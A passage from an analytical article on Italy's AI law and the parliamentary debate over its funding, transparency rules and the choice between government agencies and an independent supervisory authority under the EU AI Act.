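Ascani was largely right that the bill brought no new money. It contained a financial invariance clause, and the billion euros in article 23 would come through an existing fund. The one clear exception is article 21, which authorises 300,000 euros a year for 2025 and 2026 for AI experiments at the foreign ministry.

The debate over funding was confused from the start. In April Pavanelli complained that the bill provided "only" 300 million euros. Andrea Caroppo of Forza Italia, one of the two rapporteurs guiding the bill through the committees, replied that 300 million was a lot for a national AI market worth 1.2 billion. Neither explained the 300 million figure, which does not appear in the summary of the bill that the other rapporteur had just read out. Butti denied that other countries were investing far more than Italy and said one had to consider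 the period over which they would spend the money.

The PD's favourite comparison, between the Italian bill and the 100 billion euros that its dossier says France had "made available" for AI, was also flawed. Most of the French total, announced in February 2025, consisted of pledges from private and foreign investors rather than French government funding.

Ascani's amendment 23.01 would have created a fund of 50 million euros over three years for turning AI research into products. Her amendment 23.02 would have created a "natural intelligence fund" of 400 million euros a year for the same period. She also wanted to reserve the billion euros in article 23 for AI companies, instead of sharing it with cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. The committees rejected all three proposals. They could not vote on an Azione amendment to remove the financial invariance clause, because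 the chairs had ruled it inadmissible.

In her speech, Ascani said that AI could help reduce deaths at work and that there was "no trace" of this in the bill. However, Article 11 lists protecting workers' physical and mental integrity among the purposes of AI at work, and requires that its use be safe. The PD's amendment 11.4 would have added an explicit reference to workplace safety, but this would not have changed much. Her complaint is stronger if she meant practical help, such as funding for systems that detect when a worker is too close to a machine, because the law provides none.

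Her complaint that the bill neglected health research is the weakest of the four. Article 8 declares the use of data to develop medical AI to be of significant public interest. It lets non-profit bodies, research hospitals and companies working with them reuse health data, stripped of direct identifiers, without asking patients for consent again. They must inform patients, which they can do through a general notice on a website, and notify the Garante, which has thirty days to block the project. The Chamber removed the requirement for ethics committee approval. Article 9 requires the health minister to simplify the rules further. These provisions are among the more concrete parts of the law, though one could object that they give researchers too much freedom, or that they give them no money.

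Ascani had a better case on election deepfakes, although the law does offer some protection against them. The new deepfake offence protects candidates like anyone else, and article 26 also increases the penalty for interfering with citizens' political rights when the offender uses AI. Ghirra of AVS proposed the clause protecting democratic debate from unlawful interference, in an amendment that the majority reworded twice before accepting.

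None of these provisions is designed for election campaigns. The deepfake offence requires actual harm to a person, and the committees rejected an M5S proposal to punish the mere danger of harm. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could qualify, but one of anonymous officials burning ballot papers might not, because it harms the vote but not necessarily any identifiable person. Even where the offence applies, a conviction will come long after the election. The law has no labelling rule specific to campaign material and no fast procedure for removing it. A separate bill on AI in election campaigns, A.C. 2212, does not appear to have become law.

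### More transparency but no new duties

In her closing speech Ascani complained that the government had repeatedly refused to write transparency into the bill, "starting with the definitions". She asked whether the government was answering to Italians or to some friend outside Europe, presumably Elon Musk, who laid down the law in tweets. She offered no evidence that anyone abroad had influenced the votes. Transparency is missing from the definitions, but it appears in three paragraphs of article 3. The PD did not get the specific obligations it wanted, such as the registers of training material, the labels, and disclosure of how the state police's facial recognition system works.

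These obligations are hard to reconcile with the PD's success on article 16, which deals with training data and algorithms. The party welcomed the article's ban on duties beyond the AI Act as "indispensable" to avoid slowing development. But the PD wanted a complete register of protected works, while the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training content. The PD's proposed labels would also have gone further than the Act.

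The AI Act already regulates many of the publishers that would have had to label content, and the register would clearly have burdened developers. This weakens any reply the PD could make that the ban protects companies that build AI systems while the duty to label would fall on publishers. The amendments would have been more coherent if they had spared small firms and demanded more from the largest developers, which is close to the spirit of Ascani's attack on oligarchies. The AI Act leaves Italy little room to impose such duties alone, so anyone who wants fuller disclosure from the companies behind the largest models would do better to seek it at EU level.

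## Government agencies or an independent authority

Near the end of her June 2025 speech, Ascani told the Chamber it was "una follia" (madness) to think that a government could manage AI through agencies whose heads it appoints. She reminded the governing parties that being in the majority is temporary, and said that once in opposition they would find out what it means for the government of the day, rather than independent authorities, to control AI systems.

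Just before that, according to the verbatim record of the Camera dei deputati, she had also complained that the government first gave everything to ACN and AgID, then called in the Garante, then AGCOM, and then a committee to coordinate them all, evidently because it had noticed that the arrangement had become unmanageable.

Solving one of these problems would not necessarily solve the other. A single agency under the Prime Minister would simplify oversight but would not be independent, while six independent regulators could still interfere with each other's work.

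### What article 20 gives to whom

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 makes AgID the notifying authority and ACN the market surveillance authority. It also gives both agencies the task of promoting AI, though ACN's role is limited to cybersecurity. The two agencies run the regulatory sandboxes together.

The article leaves the powers of the financial regulators in place. The Garante still enforces data protection law, and AGCOM still coordinates Italy's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

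The coordinating committee is based in the Prime Minister's office. Its three members are the directors of AgID and ACN and the head of the government's digital transformation department, which reports to Butti. The Garante and AGCOM are not members, so the committee is better placed to resolve a dispute between AgID and ACN than one between either agency and an independent regulator.

### How the government controls the agencies

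The Prime Minister appoints ACN's director for up to four years, can extend the appointment for up to four more, and can dismiss the director. AgID holds a public selection for its director, but the Prime Minister or a delegated minister makes the appointment and sets the agency's general direction. Meloni has delegated cybersecurity to under-secretary Alfredo Mantovano and digital policy to under-secretary Butti.

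By contrast, each house of Parliament elects two of the Garante's four members for a single seven-year term, and no minister can give them instructions. The choice of members is still political because the parties make it, but a new government has to keep the members already in office.

Roberto Baldoni became ACN's first director in 2021, under Mario Draghi's government, and resigned in March 2023, less than five months after Meloni took office. Her government then chose his successor.

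Ascani cited no case of either agency yielding to a minister. Her argument is about incentives, and it is strongest where the state itself uses AI. ACN has little reason to be lenient with a foreign chatbot. But suppose the social security institute uses AI to decide who qualifies for a benefit, and the system wrongly refuses thousands of families a few months before an election. ACN's director would have to order a public body to correct or withdraw the system, knowing that the Prime Minister could end the director's career at the agency.

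In a similar case in the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and later that year the country's independent data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros. A government agency might have done the same, but it would have found it harder to fine another part of the government.

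### Does the AI Act require an independent authority?

Zucconi said in the June debate that Italy had two authorities "in conformity with the AI Act". He was right about the number, since Article 70 requires at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and otherwise leaves the organisation largely to each state. But the article also requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

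In March 2024 Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2024), argued that these requirements follow directly from the "constitutional" dimension of the EU's AI rules. On this view, a body that protects fundamental rights needs more distance from the government than one that checks the safety of consumer products. The Garante was also proposing itself for the role, though this does not make its argument wrong.

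However, the wording comes from product safety law. Villani (2024) notes in *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act* that the Act's market surveillance authorities operate under a 2019 EU regulation on checking products. That regulation already required such authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, and member states kept using ministries in this role. EU lawmakers use stronger wording when they want more independence than this. The General Data Protection Regulation requires "complete independence" of data protection authorities, and the Digital Services Act requires the same of its national coordinators.

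A government agency can therefore probably satisfy article 70, as long as ministers stay out of its individual decisions. Article 20 of the Italian law does not explicitly ban such interference. Adding a ban would have had no drawback and would have met part of Ascani's complaint.

The case for the agencies is also practical. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and ACN already employed several hundred people, many of them technical staff. Italy missed the deadline by about ten weeks even without creating a new body.

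Barabotti gave another reason in the same debate, calling AI and cybersecurity pillars of national security. That is a good argument for letting ACN test whether attackers can manipulate an AI system, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether software that ranks job applicants discriminates against women.

The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems used for law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes. For these, Article 74(8) requires a state to choose either a data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police. The body must neither seek nor take instructions, and must have its own staff and a separate budget. Its members' terms must last at least four years, and the state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions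 for the job.

ACN does not meet these conditions. Leaving police AI to ACN would have broken the Act, and Zucconi's claim would have been wrong for the most sensitive uses. The government dealt with the problem a year later in its draft decree on the authorities. The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) makes the Garante the market surveillance authority for these systems and cites article 74(8) as the reason.

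### The European Commission's opinion

The Commission had commented on the bill in early November 2024, in detailed opinion C(2024) 7814. EU countries must notify the Commission of draft technical rules, and it can object if they might obstruct the single market. Opponents of the two agencies have often cited this opinion, but accounts of its content differ.

Burelli (2025), relying on an annex to the Chamber's proceedings, reports in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* that the opinion concerned the preference for data centres in Italy and the rules on labelling AI content, but not the authorities.

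The civil society groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes write in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025) that the Commission also reminded Italy that its AI authorities must be as independent as Directive 2016/680 requires. They add that AgID and ACN do not meet this requirement, because both carry out government policy and the Prime Minister's office chooses their heads.

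Both accounts could be correct. The Commission can add comments to its formal objections, and a remark about the authorities may have been such a comment. But the groups probably read too much into it, because the AI Act applies the directive's standard only to the uses in article 74(8). The groups concede that the directive allows a government to appoint the members, but reply that the body must then be free from the government's influence. That is a fair reading of the directive, but it does not extend the standard to all AI.

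The Commission's opinion also counts against one of Ascani's proposals. According to Burelli, the bill's original labelling rule, which required a notice at the beginning and end of any content made or altered with AI, overlapped unlawfully with the AI Act. Ascani proposed almost the same notices in amendment 3.9, about six months after the Commission had objected.

### The PD's alternative

The PD's own bill, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024), proposed an independent authority for AI and for neurotechnologies, which are devices that record or stimulate brain activity. Thirty-seven senators signed the bill, numbered 1245, on 25 September 2024. Ascani sits in the Chamber of Deputies, so the bill is her party's proposal rather than hers.

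The authority would be based in Genoa and have a president and two other members. The Prime Minister's office would publish a call for candidates, put the applicants on a list and draw three names by lot. People would be ineligible if they had held elected office in the previous five years, had recent conflicts of interest or had sat on the board of another independent authority. Members would serve a single five-year term. For three years afterwards, they could not work for companies that the authority had investigated or specifically regulated.

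The independent authority could demand documents, hear complaints, inspect companies and public bodies, order them to stop unlawful conduct and impose fines. It would also approve certifiers and run test environments, and it could set up a national register of the algorithms that public offices use.

The bill provides for an initial staff of 50 and a budget of 10 million euros in 2025 and 15 million a year from 2026. Digital service providers with a turnover above 50 million euros would fund it through a levy of 0.035%, so a company with a turnover of 100 million would pay 35,000 euros. To raise 15 million, the levy would need to reach companies with a combined turnover of about 43 billion. The bill does not specify whether turnover is counted in Italy or worldwide.

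The lottery would make it hard for a government to appoint an ally, but the bill does not make clear who would check the candidates' qualifications. A government could word the call for candidates narrowly or let weak candidates onto the list. The bill also lets the cabinet remove the whole board for prolonged inactivity if two thirds of the members of the relevant parliamentary committees agree. This threshold is high, but Directive 2016/680 does not list inactivity as a ground for dismissal, so the clause might need changing before the authority could supervise the police.

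The bill's definition of AI was also out of date. It followed the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, as did the M5S amendment that the joint committees later rejected, although the final Act was already in force.

The idea of an independent authority owes a good deal to civil society. Six months earlier, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024), had called for a new body with its own budget, staff from several disciplines and a public register of algorithms. In their 2025 update, they say that the PD senators drew on their proposal. But the two plans differ on appointments:

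| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Term |
|---|---|---|
| ACN | The Prime Minister | Up to 4 years, renewable |
| Garante | Parliament | 7 years, not renewable |
| Authority in bill 1245 | A draw among applicants | 5 years, not renewable |
| Authority in the civil society plan | A transparent parliamentary procedure | Longer than a parliament's normal five years |

The groups wanted long terms so that appointments would not follow the electoral cycle. They cited the anti-corruption authority, whose board serves six years, as an example. Their plan would give Parliament a say in appointments, which the PD's lottery removes, but party leaders could then bargain over the seats.

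Bill 1245 does not appear to have come to a vote. The PD also failed to change the choice of authorities through amendments. None of the four that the joint committees approved in June 2025 changed article 20, and the final law names the same two agencies as the government's original text. Ascani's successful amendment to article 28 affected ACN's choice of partners but not who appoints its director.

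### A police force uses facial recognition

If the police have security camera footage of an armed robbery and want software to compare the robber's face with a set of photographs, they need permission for the search. Somebody also has to check that the software is good enough, and somebody has to check what happens to the images.

The decree on policing covers the first of these. Mantovano presented it in June 2026 as the product of "constant dialogue" with the EU, according to Briotti (2026), in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, and the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised that it would not create a Big Brother. *Riconoscimento facciale con l'IA, il governo accelera ma Pd e M5S insorgono* (Barbera, 2026) reports that the PD and M5S objected mainly to collecting biometric data in advance from people who were not suspects.

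Ministers approved an amended decree on facial recognition on 4 August, after a warning from the EU and a week of quarrels between Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Vinciguerra writes in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) that both a prosecutor and a judge must now examine a request, and that the police may not keep a permanent biometric archive. The police must delete the images after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

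The Garante supervises the system under the AI Act and the handling of the images under data protection law. ACN may advise on cybersecurity, but it does not decide whether the system complies with the Act. The Garante has opposed the interior ministry before, giving an unfavourable opinion in 2021 on Sari Real Time, a system for recognising faces in live video.

Under the PD's bill, the new authority would check the software and the Garante would still check the data. Both would be independent, but the police would have two supervisors instead of one. The bill contains no special procedure for police searches, so permission for them would depend on other laws.

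In this case, the government's arrangement is about as independent as the PD's, and simpler, because Italy had little choice under the AI Act. Ascani's objection is stronger for the benefits system described earlier, because article 74(8) does not cover welfare and ACN would supervise that system.

### Too many supervisors?

Having the Garante supervise police AI systems made supervision more independent but added another market surveillance authority. The draft decree has five: ACN, the Garante and the three financial regulators. AgID approves the certifiers, and other authorities check products that contain AI, such as medical devices.

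Under the draft, three authorities would supervise a bank's use of AI. The Bank of Italy would supervise the software that assesses borrowers, ACN the software that ranks job applicants, and the Garante the use of personal data in both. ACN and the authority for medical devices would jointly inspect products such as AI-assisted scanners. If the authorities disagreed about who was responsible, the enterprise ministry would call a technical meeting. The draft also requires the authorities to sign agreements on sharing information.

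Ascani was wrong to treat the whole arrangement as the government's improvisation. The Garante's data protection powers and AGCOM's role under the Digital Services Act would have existed regardless of the bill. The AI Act also makes financial supervisors the normal choice for high-risk AI in finance. The coordinating committee appears to have been part of the government's plan from the start.

The PD's bill would have removed some of the complexity by replacing AgID and ACN in their main AI roles with one authority, giving citizens and companies a single point of contact. But the bill lists seven other bodies, including both agencies, that would have had to cooperate with that authority. Even the civil society groups that warned against fragmentation at one stage proposed dividing the work between a new authority for notification and the existing competition authority for market surveillance.

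The government rushed the draft decree to Parliament on 3 July 2026, before it had the opinions of the Garante, ACN or AgID, and asked the committees to start work because the matter was urgent. Parliament therefore began examining how the authorities should work together before hearing from three of them.

### The agencies so far

AgID and ACN have had little chance to show how they will use their powers, because the decree that sets them out has been in force only since late October. The draft allowed the market surveillance authorities to demand information from providers, inspect them without warning and impose fines. No fine or order by ACN under the AI Act appears to be public yet. AgID's best-known work on AI is a set of guidelines for public offices, which it opened to consultation in February 2025, before Law 132/2025 was passed.

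Ascani does not appear to have discussed the subject publicly since her speech. The rules on most of the systems that worry her, including AI that decides on welfare benefits, will apply from December 2027. Italy must hold a general election by then, so the first government to receive an unfavourable finding from ACN may not be the one that designed the arrangement.
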